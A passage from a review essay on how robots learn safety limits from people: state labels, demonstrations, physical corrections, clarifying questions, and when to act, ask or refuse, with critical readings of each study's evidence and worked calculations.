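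All four versions had the filter, so the study can't show how much the demonstrations added. Measuring that would require comparing them with the same robot without a filter and, ideally, one with a fixed distance chosen by an engineer. Both safety scales were questionnaires, and ratings can rise for reasons unrelated to the robot's movements. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), one participant felt safer beside an adaptive robot because they knew that "it is programmed to make me feel safer". People who have spent an hour teaching a robot might react the same way. A future study could control for this by sometimes giving participants another person's limits without telling them.

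### Can it learn from labels that are half wrong?

People will make mistakes when they label states, so Yang, Chen and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the labels. They report strong performance "even when up to 50% of the labels are wrong". The results are averages over several training runs:

| Labels flipped | Driving: finished | Driving: crashed | Block: finished | Block: toppled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
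| None | 52.3% | 3.3% | 99.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 44.0% | 8.3% | 77.6% | 17.0% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 5.3% | 64.7% | 3.0% |

The block results contradict the claim. Success fell by two thirds when a quarter of the labels were wrong. It was higher when half were wrong, but with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so some training runs must have gone well and others very badly. The block rarely toppled when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but about two thirds of the runs ended with it neither toppled nor at the target, so it may have stayed upright because the robot hardly pushed it.

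The driving results look better, but they are hard to believe as a test of 50% noise. The data contained equal numbers of safe and nearly dangerous states, so if a random half of the labels were wrong, a state labelled "safe" would be as likely to be nearly dangerous as safe, and no method could learn the difference. In another test, the network rated every dangerous state as safe and the car crashed in 73.7% of runs, so the rest of the filter can't explain the low crash rate either. The flips may not have been random, as the researchers do not explain how they chose which labels to flip.

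That other test dealt with a more likely problem, too many safe examples, since people find safe states easier to show than nearly dangerous ones. The driving system worked with two safe states for every dangerous one but failed at four to one. The block system worked at four to one, but its success rate fell to 35.7% at ten to one. A robot that learns this way should count the examples of each kind and ask for more of the kind it has too few of.

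SECURE also assumes that every state in a task demonstration is safe. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot arm several manipulation tasks, and about 4% of their demonstrations could have damaged the robot or its task board if replayed. If demonstrations of serving coffee were unsafe at the same rate, and independently of each other, about 18% of people who gave five demonstrations would give at least one unsafe one.

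### Learning from the route nobody takes

Marking limits takes time and covers only the dangers a person thinks to show. A robot could instead watch how people already do the task. If the owner always carries coffee round the pale rug, even though walking across it would be shorter, the rug is probably off limits.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an algorithm that infers unsafe regions from safe demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator takes a safe route that is close to the best by a known measure, such as distance. Any better route that obeys the known constraints must then break an unknown one, or the demonstrator would have taken it. The algorithm divides the space into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells such that every demonstrated route avoids all of them and every better route crosses at least one.

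The routes that a demonstrator does not take reveal a lot about which areas are forbidden. A grid of 25 cells has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible forbidden areas. In one example, four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and the more efficient routes that the demonstrator had not taken reduced them to three. No further demonstration could have distinguished between those three.

Chou and colleagues also prove that only the outer edge of a forbidden area can be learned with certainty. Any short cut across the middle of the rug crosses its edge, so a ban on the edge alone would explain why nobody takes one. This hardly matters for a robot on wheels, but an arm could reach the middle from above.

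Real people don't always take the lowest-cost route. When people steered in a driving simulator, the researchers therefore treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was more than 10% lower than that of the route the person took. If the difference was smaller, they assigned a lower probability that the route was unsafe. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probability from the start. They assume that people usually take good routes but sometimes take worse ones, with

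$$
P(\text{route}) \propto e^{R(\text{route})}
$$

where $R$ is a known reward, such as minus the distance. Suppose a possible constraint would rule out routes that people would otherwise take with total probability $p$. If none of $N$ demonstrations breaks it, adding the constraint makes the demonstrations more likely by a factor of

$$
\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}
$$

The algorithm adds the constraint with the largest $p$, repeats the calculation, and stops when another constraint would hardly improve the fit.

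Suppose there are four equally good routes from the kitchen to the sofa, one of them across the rug, and none of 20 demonstrations uses that one. Without a prohibition, each demonstration avoids the rug with probability 0.75, so the chance that all 20 do is

$$
0.75^{20} \approx 0.003
$$

or about 0.3%. A prohibition makes the observations about 315 times as likely. After only five demonstrations, chance would explain the same pattern 24% of the time.

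The probability that the rug is allowed also depends on how common forbidden routes are, so it isn't 0.3%. If only one route in a thousand is forbidden in homes like this one, a factor of 315 raises the probability that the rug is forbidden to about 24%. The robot also has to consider all four routes, and the chance that 20 demonstrations miss at least one of them is about 1.3%. A real floor has hundreds of patches that people rarely cross, so some will look forbidden by chance.

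Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They had first learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three patches of floor outside it as off limits. The algorithm requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so if a single guest walked across the rug, it would not learn that the rug is off limits.

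### Habit looks like a prohibition

The calculation with four routes treats the 20 demonstrations as independent choices, but people have habits. If an owner always goes round by the window because she did so on her first day in the house, her 20 demonstrations reflect only one choice. The algorithm would still assign a high probability to the other three routes all being forbidden.

A drawback that the robot doesn't know about has a similar effect. Suppose the fourth route crosses creaky floorboards, so the owner takes it only one time in 50 to avoid waking the baby. The chance that she avoids it 20 times in a row is 67%, but a robot that treats all four routes as equally good calculates 0.3% and infers that the route is forbidden.

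Collecting more demonstrations doesn't solve this, because they all contain the same habit or hidden cost. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, which is why these methods generally assume that the reward is known. Yang and Sibai acknowledge a version of this problem in their method, which compares expert demonstrations with what a reference controller would do. If the expert departs from that controller for reasons other than safety, the method still treats the states the expert avoids as forbidden. Their four simulated tests don't show how the method would cope with a person's habits, because the demonstrations came from software that departed from the reference controller only for safety.

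It matters whether the robot has learned to avoid a place when possible (a penalty) or always (a prohibition). If the other routes are blocked and somebody needs their medicine, the robot should cross the creaky boards. Demonstrations of different tasks can help to distinguish the two, since an owner who avoids the rug on the way to the sofa, the window and the front door is less likely to be following a habit. A recording from before the rug arrived would also help, like the walks through the empty room.

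It may be simplest for the robot to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), one version of the robot explains which part of a task it doesn't understand, and the person then demonstrates just that part. A robot that suspects the rug is off limits could ask the owner whether it is or whether she just prefers the other route, and she could answer in a few seconds.

### Should people set their own limits?

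Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that a robot's safety limits should adapt to each user. Just as some passengers want a slow, cautious driver and others find one frustrating, people differ in how cautious they want a robot to be, and they may stop using one that doesn't suit them. The paper proposes that users label examples of a robot's behaviour as safe, risky or unsafe, and that a personal filter learned from these labels work alongside the existing filters for the robot and the task. A robot that does several jobs would need different limits for each, since people may tolerate less risk from an arm that pours water than from one that wipes a table. This position paper reports no experiment, so its claim that such filters would increase adoption is untested.

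People may set their limits too loosely. SECURE's participants judged distances by moving their arms around a stationary robot. A hand reaching for a book at 1 m/s travels 20 cm between two of the robot's commands, and the motion model the researchers describe predicts the robot's movement but not the hand's. Someone who marked only the last 5 cm as too close could therefore be hit even if the robot followed their limits perfectly. The definition of nearly dangerous states rules out such a thin margin, but SECURE cannot check whether a person's labels satisfy it.

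Prabhakar and Billard's combination of filters suggests a remedy. If $h_{\text{fixed}}$ is the engineers' barrier function and $h_{\text{own}}$ the user's, the robot can use

$$
h(s) = \min\{\, h_{\text{fixed}}(s),\; h_{\text{own}}(s) \,\}
$$

A state is then allowed only if both functions allow it, so users can tighten the engineers' limits but not loosen them. Suppose the engineers require 25 cm. If Ana asks for 50 cm and Ben for 5 cm, the robot keeps 50 cm from Ana and 25 cm from Ben. If it can't tell people apart, it has to keep 50 cm from everybody. A limit that Ben sets for himself also shouldn't apply to a visiting child.

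This seems to be the right arrangement for injuries. There is less reason to overrule the owner about a stained rug or a slow delivery, where the owner is the one affected. Fixed limits can also reassure people. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), users reported feeling safer because the designers had confined the arm's movements to the edge of the table.

Prabhakar and Billard also want limits to change as people gain experience. A user would save a lot of time by relabeling old examples instead of recording new ones, and the robot would ask mainly about those near the boundary, where opinions are most likely to have changed. But people who get used to a robot may relax their limits even if it has not become safer, and may come to rely on it too much. It would be safer to let users tighten their limits at any time but loosen them only after the robot has shown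 that it can stop in time at the shorter distance.

Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, personalize the warning and leave the boundary alone. Their user steers a flying robot with a device that pushes back against the hand near an obstacle. The push is proportional to the difference between the user's command and the command that a barrier function would allow, which must satisfy

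$$
\ddot{h} \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot{h}
$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\ddot h$ is the margin's acceleration. The numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ determine how early and how strongly the device responds. Few users could choose them directly, so the user flies once with standard settings, watches a replay, and adjusts the force at a few moments. Software fills in the forces between those moments and finds the values of $k_1$ and $k_2$ that best reproduce them. A user might ask for an early, firm push near pedestrians and a weaker one near walls.

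In simulation and on hardware, this brought the forces closer to those the user had demonstrated. This shows a better fit to the user's preferences, but not that there were fewer collisions. The robot still follows the user's command exactly, so a user who has asked for a faint, late push can fly through the fixed boundary.

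## Correcting a robot arm while it moves

In Zhang and Tron's experiments, the machine pushes against the user's hand, but people can also push a machine to correct its movement. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug from a cabinet to a table, and someone nearby sees that the mug is high enough to break if it slips. They can take hold of the arm and push it down.

Most robots that work in contact with people treat such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm behaves as if springs held it to its planned route. It gives way when someone pushes, which protects the person, but it returns to the route as soon as they let go, so a person who wants the mug kept low has to keep pushing until it reaches the table. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the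 robot has the wrong goal, since people rarely push a robot that is already doing what they want.

### From a push to new weights

The robot describes each possible route by a few features, such as the mug's height above the table, its tilt and its nearness to a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and a negative weight makes the robot avoid that feature. The robot totals each feature along a route $\xi$ to get the list $\Phi(\xi)$. It then takes the route with the highest value of $\hat\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\hat\theta$ is its current estimate of the weights the person has in mind.

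A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot has to estimate the whole route the person would have preferred. It bends its planned route, $\xi_R$, in the direction of the push to get a new route, $\xi_H$, that changes smoothly on either side of the point where the person pushed.

Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people push towards routes they value more, but avoid large changes because pushing takes effort:

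$$
P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \propto e^{\,\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) \,-\, \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}
$$

The weights that best explain the push are therefore those that make the bent route score much better than the planned one. Taken alone, this would favour ever larger weights, so the researchers add a penalty for moving far from the current estimate. After an approximation, the robot looks for the $\theta$ that maximizes

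$$
\theta \cdot \big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{2\alpha} \lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2
$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

$$
\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha \big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]
$$

Each weight shifts by the difference between the corrected and planned routes, multiplied by a learning rate $\alpha$. Here is one update with invented numbers, where each feature runs from 0 to 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$:

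| Feature | Planned | After push | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above table | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Tilt of the mug | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Nearness to laptop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Before the push, the robot gave no weight to height, and now it favors staying low. It replans its route immediately, so the rest of the delivery changes too, even where nobody touched the arm. But the push also tipped the mug a little, so the robot now gives less weight to keeping it level.

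### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the Berkeley university community, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup and made one mistake in each of three tasks: tilting the cup, carrying it too high, or carrying it over a laptop. Participants did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control.

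Participants pushed the learning robot with less total force and for less time than they did under impedance control, and the cup's path came closer to the intended one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.10 on average, against 1.70 for impedance control. But they did not find it more predictable (4.70 against 4.90), which matters for safety because a person standing beside an arm needs to know where it will go next. One participant said that after a hard push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode".

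It is unsurprising that a robot that learns did better than one that can't. The test was also easier than a real kitchen. The researchers chose the goals and showed participants both the wrong route and the right one beforehand, so nobody had to notice a danger. In each task the robot had to learn only one weight, and the feature it applied to was set in advance. The results show that the robot followed a correction, but the researchers did not count spills or broken cups.

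A robot whose list of features leaves out the actual danger may learn something false. If someone pushes the arm away from a candle and the robot's features cover only height, tilt and the laptop, it will attribute the push to whichever of those changed. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because such methods estimate which of the robot's hypotheses is right without checking whether any of them is.

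### When a push changes too much

In the example, the robot also learned a weaker penalty on tilt, which the person didn't intend to teach. It is hard to push an arm with seven joints so that only one feature changes, and a push that lowers the cup will often tilt it too. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) proposes updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. Height changed by 0.4 and tilt by 0.2 in the example, so the weight on height would still move to −0.2, but the weight on tilt would stay at −0.5.

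They first tried this with a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body while trying to lower the cup. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two rules gave the same result with a simulated person who pushed perfectly.

The results with 12 real people were mixed. When both the height and the tilt were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the intended ones. When only the height was wrong, it disturbed the weight on tilt less but learned the height less accurately. This may be because the rule ignores the change in height whenever a push happens to tilt the cup more than it lowers it. In both tasks the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also felt they had less to undo, although they knew which version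 they were using. How long and how hard they pushed did not differ significantly, and there was no overall difference in how well the arm carried the cup. The rule seems to reduce mistaken updates, but this study doesn't show that it made the deliveries safer.

### Ruling out constraints

A weight penalises a path but doesn't forbid it. Suppose the robot adds half a centimetre to a path's length for every centimetre that passes above the laptop. Going straight across 30 cm of laptop then adds 15 cm. If the way round is 20 cm longer than the straight path, the robot will still carry the coffee over the keyboard.

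In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the robot learns a constraint instead. The person indicates only a direction, such as "left" or "up", and the robot ignores how hard they push. *Learning From Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2022) gives the reason for using only the direction. If the size of a correction also counts, people have to choose it carefully and can easily over-correct.

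The robot uses model predictive control, which means that it plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and plans again. Every plan $\xi$ must satisfy

$$
g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1 \phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r \phi_r(\xi) \le 0
$$

where the $\phi$ are known features and the $r$ numbers in $\theta$ are unknown. Each possible $\theta$ is a possible constraint. The robot starts with a box that contains all the values it will consider, and makes a guess in the middle.

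Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, a correction points towards a plan that is better for the task and safety combined, with safety counting for more as the robot gets closer to the boundary. If the person says "left", the robot can therefore discard every $\theta$ under which going left would have made the plan worse. These values all lie on one side of a flat cut through the current guess. The method also assumes that people correct a robot before it becomes unsafe, so the robot discards any constraint that its current plan already breaks.

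The next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. A cut through that centre removes at least $1/r$ of the region's volume, whichever way the person points.

### How many corrections it takes

Several values of $\theta$ will usually be good enough for the person. Suppose they include a ball of radius $\rho$. Correct cuts never remove this ball, so the remaining region can't become smaller than it, which limits the number of corrections to

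$$
K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(V_{\text{ball}} / V_{\text{box}}\big)}{\ln\!\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{r}\big)} \right\rceil
$$

In one simulated example, the robot had to learn two numbers, each from a range 8 wide, with $\rho = 0.02$. The box has an area of 64 and the ball (here a circle) has an area of $\pi \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.00126$, so

$$
\frac{\ln(0.00126/64)}{\ln(0.5)} \approx 15.6
$$

or at most 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues print 17.28, apparently because they left out the $\pi$. With simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average, while an adapted older method that also used the size of each correction needed 240.

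The limit rises steeply with the number of unknowns. With ten unknowns instead of two and the same ranges, the formula gives a limit of 560 corrections, which is too many for household use. In practice the method may need far fewer. A simulated arm with five unknowns learned its constraint in 25 to 30 corrections, while the formula's limit was 69.

The guarantee also requires the box to contain the right constraint. If it doesn't, the guesses drift towards the edge, and the robot can report that none of its constraints fit. This is much better than learning the wrong thing from a push away from a candle and not reporting a problem. However, the researchers tested this by making the box too small, not by leaving out a feature.

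Wrong corrections are a more serious weakness, because a wrong correction can permanently rule out the right constraint. Xie and colleagues say this was the main reason for failures when real people used the system. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that tolerates a high percentage of mistakes. But that method learns a reward from people's preferences, so it would need to be adapted to learn a constraint from corrections.

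### A drone, a slot and a watering pot

Fifteen students at Arizona State University tried the 2024 system in two simulation games and on a real arm. They corrected the simulated robots with a keyboard and the real arm by moving it with their hands.

| Task | Trials | Successful | Corrections per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flies through a gate | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm reaches through a slot | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
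| Real arm pours water into a sink as it moves | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Participants succeeded in 84% of trials with the real arm, which is encouraging because most had never operated robot hardware. But the study had no comparison condition, so we can't tell how they would have done with another way of correcting the robot.

The drone passed through the gate six times in a row in every successful trial, but what it had learned matched only the gate's top edge. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone never came near the bottom edge and nobody corrected it there. If the target were below the gate, the drone would probably crash. People can correct only the mistakes they see, so a robot that has behaved well for a month on one route may have learned very little about another.

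In the pouring task, a trial counted as successful if more than 50 g of water landed in the sink. Water that missed the sink did not count against the robot, so the 84% does not measure how often it avoided a spill.

### Finding a constraint by asking questions

When a push is ambiguous, words can make clear what the person meant. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes describe PARSEC, a program that helps people choose a constraint after a robot has done something wrong. The robot asks what the problem was, and the person answers in a sentence. The program then searches a tree with kinds of things and particular objects in its upper levels and complete constraints, such as keeping a cup above a bowl, at its leaves.

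If the person says "The cup was too close", the program scores each point in the tree by how well it matches those words. It starts with the combination of "cup" and "distance", then asks yes-or-no questions until the person confirms a constraint. Any number, such as a minimum distance of 15 cm, comes last. The robot tries the task again with the new constraint and asks for another explanation if it still fails.

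The evidence is a case study in which people with varying robotics experience, from none to a great deal, watched videos of an arm doing three tasks wrongly and then correctly. In the wrong versions, the arm spilled a drink while handing it over, poured onto the table because somebody had moved the bowl, and moved a cup too close to a person. Each participant wrote a sentence about what the robot should change, and the researchers later fed the 18 usable answers into the program.

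PARSEC needed fewer questions on average than a version without the tree or one that ignored the person's sentence. Across all 18 answers, the difference was significant for the handover and the close pass but not for the pouring (p = 0.1). The researchers also report much stronger results for all three tasks, but these come from running the program 100 times on the same 18 answers. They claim PARSEC saves users time, but they counted the program's questions, and no participant answered any of them. They did not measure whether people would choose the right constraint when talking to a robot, or whether the robot would then cause less harm.

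Tabrez and colleagues' claim that physical corrections require technical users seems too strong, at least for students, because Xie and colleagues' participants succeeded in making them. Pushes and questions also seem to complement each other, since a single question such as "Is this about the laptop?" could settle which feature a push was meant to change. PARSEC still depends on a list of objects and constraints that somebody wrote beforehand, so it wouldn't find the candle either.

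### Does the correction come too late?

With all these methods, a person corrects a robot only after it has started to go wrong. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that correcting a vehicle after a crash is useless. Their system includes a separate emergency stop for when corrections don't keep the robot safe.

A person has little time to correct a moving arm. If the arm moves at 25 cm/s and the person takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and reach out, the arm travels almost 40 cm before they touch it. Participants in the Berkeley study had 15 seconds per delivery and knew in advance what the robot would do wrong. Someone reading on the sofa would react later, and someone in the next room wouldn't react.

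A robot can do the wrong thing for a while before it causes harm. If it carries a cup too high, the cup breaks only if it slips, so a person usually has time to push the arm down. But a full cup spills as soon as it tips too far. Corrections can therefore prevent harm when the danger builds gradually or when the robot has to make a second mistake before anyone gets hurt. When the harm is sudden, a correction can only help prevent it next time. That may be acceptable for a splash of water on the table, but not for a burn. To prevent burns, the robot needs limits or demonstrations before it starts.

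People can first teach the arm without the hazard. Xie and colleagues sealed the spout of the watering pot while people taught the arm, and opened it only when they were satisfied. A household could rehearse with an empty cup to see whether the arm passes over the laptop, but they might not see that the coffee sloshes when the arm turns.

Correcting a robot can also create danger. The person has to put a hand on a moving arm, and the push may spill the drink. Xie and colleagues suspect that some participants corrected the real arm too cautiously or ineffectively because they worried about safety. Learning from the correction may also change the robot's movement in ways nobody expects. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people corrected only a simulated arm because some of the methods being compared made the arm move erratically. The risk of unexpected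 movement is a good reason to keep a safety filter whose limits stay fixed whatever the robot learns from a correction.

Corrections in that study change the robot's learned internal description of the task, an example of the field moving beyond short lists of hand-written features. The study did not measure harm either.

*Pack It My Way* (2026) describes a slower approach, in which a packing robot stops when a correction is needed and hands control to an expert. The resident tells the expert what to change, and the expert moves the arm, taking its reach and grip into account. Software turns the resident's spoken commands, some of them about safety, into an object, a spatial relation and sometimes a distance. Stopping first gives everyone time to think, if the robot can stop safely. But few homes have an expert on call, and the corrections did not change the robot's basic autonomous handling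 during the study.

It also isn't clear how long a correction should last. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to finish its current task properly, and left open when it should apply what it had learned to other tasks. If the robot discards each correction after the task, it will carry coffee over the laptop again tomorrow, but if it treats every push as a general rule, it may stay away from the laptop even when its owner asks for it.

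## Robots that choose whether to act, ask or refuse

A robot that doesn't know how widely a correction applies could ask before its next delivery. If it had asked before the first one, people might not have had to correct it. A robot will sometimes guess wrong if it never asks, but constant questions are tiresome.

Language models make this harder because they can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Choosing the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The paper's method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. This statistical technique turns a model's unreliable confidence into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

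### Keeping every option that might be right

KnowNo first turns the robot's decision into a multiple-choice question. A language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

Conformal prediction uses past examples to decide how much confidence is enough:

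1. Somebody marks the right option in each example, and the software records the model's confidence in that option.
2. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, $\varepsilon$, and the software sets a threshold that the right option reached in roughly $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

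Each example's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. With $N$ examples, let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$-th smallest score. An option passes if the model's confidence in it is at least $1-\hat q$.

Suppose there are 19 examples and $\varepsilon$ is 10%. The position is 18, which belongs to the example where the model had the second-lowest confidence in the right option. If that confidence was 0.20, the threshold is 0.20. If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay on the list, so the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, the other options share the remaining 0.15, so none can reach the threshold and the robot goes ahead.

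This works even if the model is poor. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the model's confidence in the right option is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. That confidence falls below the threshold only if it is the lowest or second lowest, a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%. A poor model often gives the right option low confidence, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to an older model that was biased towards the letters D and E, the plans still met the target, but the share of cases that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

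For a task with several steps, they score each example by its lowest confidence across the steps, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete its task in at least $1-\varepsilon$ of situations if four conditions hold. The situations must resemble the examples, the model's text input must describe the objects correctly, the robot must be able to carry out the actions it chooses, and the person must answer its questions correctly.

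In a real office kitchen, a wheeled robot with an arm had a target success rate of 85%. It chose the right plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%, so the third assumption failed. It asked for help in 67% of cases, while a simpler rule with the same planning accuracy asked in 81%. In another test, a fixed arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 runs, compared with 38% without help, so the questions were useful. It asked at least one question in 92% of the runs. But the researchers simulated the person's preferences, such as liking eggs and fruit and disliking doughnuts, and assumed that the help was always correct.

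The guarantee also treats all mistakes alike. If $\varepsilon$ is 15% and one request in a hundred involves a metal bowl, the robot could get all of those wrong and still meet its target. When several options pass and none is right, the robot asks, and the person can stop it. The dangerous case is when only one option passes and it is wrong, because then the robot acts without asking.

A household would also have to supply the examples. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label, and suggest that a robot could collect such examples by talking to its user. A follow-up, *LBAP* (2024), also considers whether each option is feasible, aiming to make the robot's confidence a better guide to success.

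### Adding refusal and the cost of mistakes

KnowNo either acts or asks, and relies on the person to stop it. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds refusal and lets the robot's operator say how bad each kind of mistake would be. CATWAY is a program that checks each instruction before the robot acts on it. It estimates the probability of four conditions:

- *clear*: the robot can do it, the rules allow it, and it has one reasonable reading;
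- *ambiguous*: it has several readings that lead to different actions;
- *infeasible*: it needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks;
- *unsafe*: it breaks a safety rule, or comes from somebody who is not entitled to give it.

"Bring me the coffee" is clear if there is one cup, ambiguous if there are two, and infeasible if the only cup is upstairs and the robot can't climb. "Give the baby the hot coffee" is unsafe. Derner assigns a loss to each combination of action and condition:

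| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 because the person might insist and get the robot to carry it out. For each action, the robot multiplies each loss by the probability of its condition and adds the results. It then takes the action with the lowest total.

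Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability $p$, or unsafe. Executing it has an expected loss of $20(1-p)$, and asking has an expected loss of $p + 2(1-p)$. The robot should execute it only if

$$
20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p)
$$

which gives $18 < 19p$, or $p > 18/19$, about 94.7%. The same calculation for asking and refusing shows that the robot should refuse if $p$ is below 2/5. Between 40% and 94.7% it asks.

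With more than two conditions the method is the same. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, 5% ambiguous and 5% unsafe, the expected losses are:

- execute: $0.05 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 20 = 1.25$
- ask: $0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 1.00$
- refuse: $0.90 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 3 = 3.75$

so the robot asks.

If the same instruction had a 95% chance of being clear and a 5% chance of being unsafe, executing it would have an expected loss of 1.00 and asking 1.05, so the robot would go ahead. It does so because an unsafe action is treated as only 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question. That ratio may be about right for a stain on the rug, but few parents would accept it for a burn. With a loss of 100 instead of 20, the probability of being clear that an instruction needs before the robot acts rises to 98/99, or about 99%. The point at which the robot refuses stays the same, so an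 owner who sets a higher loss for unsafe actions gets more questions but no more refusals.

Derner chose these numbers himself, without asking operators what they would choose. Refusing can also do harm, for example if the robot won't fetch medicine that somebody needs, so one table is unlikely to suit every task. However, CATWAY lets an owner change the table without retraining anything.

### How sure is the robot?

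The thresholds are useful only if the probabilities are roughly right. A simple way to estimate them is to have the language model classify the instruction ten times and count the answers. Ten answers of "clear" don't make it certain that an instruction is clear, so the software adds a small number, $\nu$, to the count for each condition. After a unanimous vote, the probability of "clear" is

$$
\frac{10 + \nu}{10 + 4\nu}
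$$

and each of the other three conditions gets $\nu/(10+4\nu)$. With the losses above, the robot executes the instruction only if $10 + \nu > 25\nu$, which means that $\nu$ must be below 5/12.

Derner fitted $\nu$ to 432 labelled household instructions for six set-ups (three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step). The votes were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the instructions. In two set-ups, $\nu$ was slightly above 5/12, so a robot that relied on the vote alone would never carry out a clear instruction without asking. In one of these two, all 42 unanimous votes of "clear" in two new kinds of workplace were correct, so the robot's questions about those 42 instructions would have been unnecessary.

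CATWAY avoids this by also having the language model rate, from 0 to 1, how ambiguous, how infeasible and how risky the instruction is. A statistical model combines these ratings with the vote. In total, the language model must produce eleven answers per decision.

### Lower losses, mostly on paper

Derner fitted CATWAY on household instructions, then tested it unchanged on other household instructions, two new domains (a factory arm and a delivery robot) and smart-home instructions written by other researchers. The table shows the average loss per instruction across the six set-ups.

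| Method | Household (441) | New domains (181) | Smart home (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule, similar to KnowNo's | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Model told the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model writes a plan, no check | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Model told to choose an action | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household instructions, CATWAY's loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the three methods that use the language model directly. It was significantly better in all 18 comparisons, one for each method in each of six set-ups. It was significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons in the new domains and 10 of 18 in the smart home. Outside the household tests, telling the model the losses worked about as well as CATWAY in four of the six set-ups, and it needs one answer per decision instead of eleven. The conformal rule, fitted on the same examples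 as CATWAY, did as well as CATWAY in both the new domains and the smart home.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any set-up. Of its 852 decisions on these instructions, 849 were immediate refusals and three were questions. The conformal rule also executed none, and the model that simply chose an action executed one in 852, so the results don't show that CATWAY prevents more unsafe actions than a simpler method. CATWAY's lower losses come almost entirely from handling other instructions better, since a single unsafe execution adds 20 to that model's total household loss of about 2,190, or less than 1%.

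CATWAY was also more cautious, executing 72% of the clear household instructions, while the model that simply chose an action executed 92%. Under Derner's losses this caution is justified, because the less cautious model made more mistakes on the other kinds of instruction.

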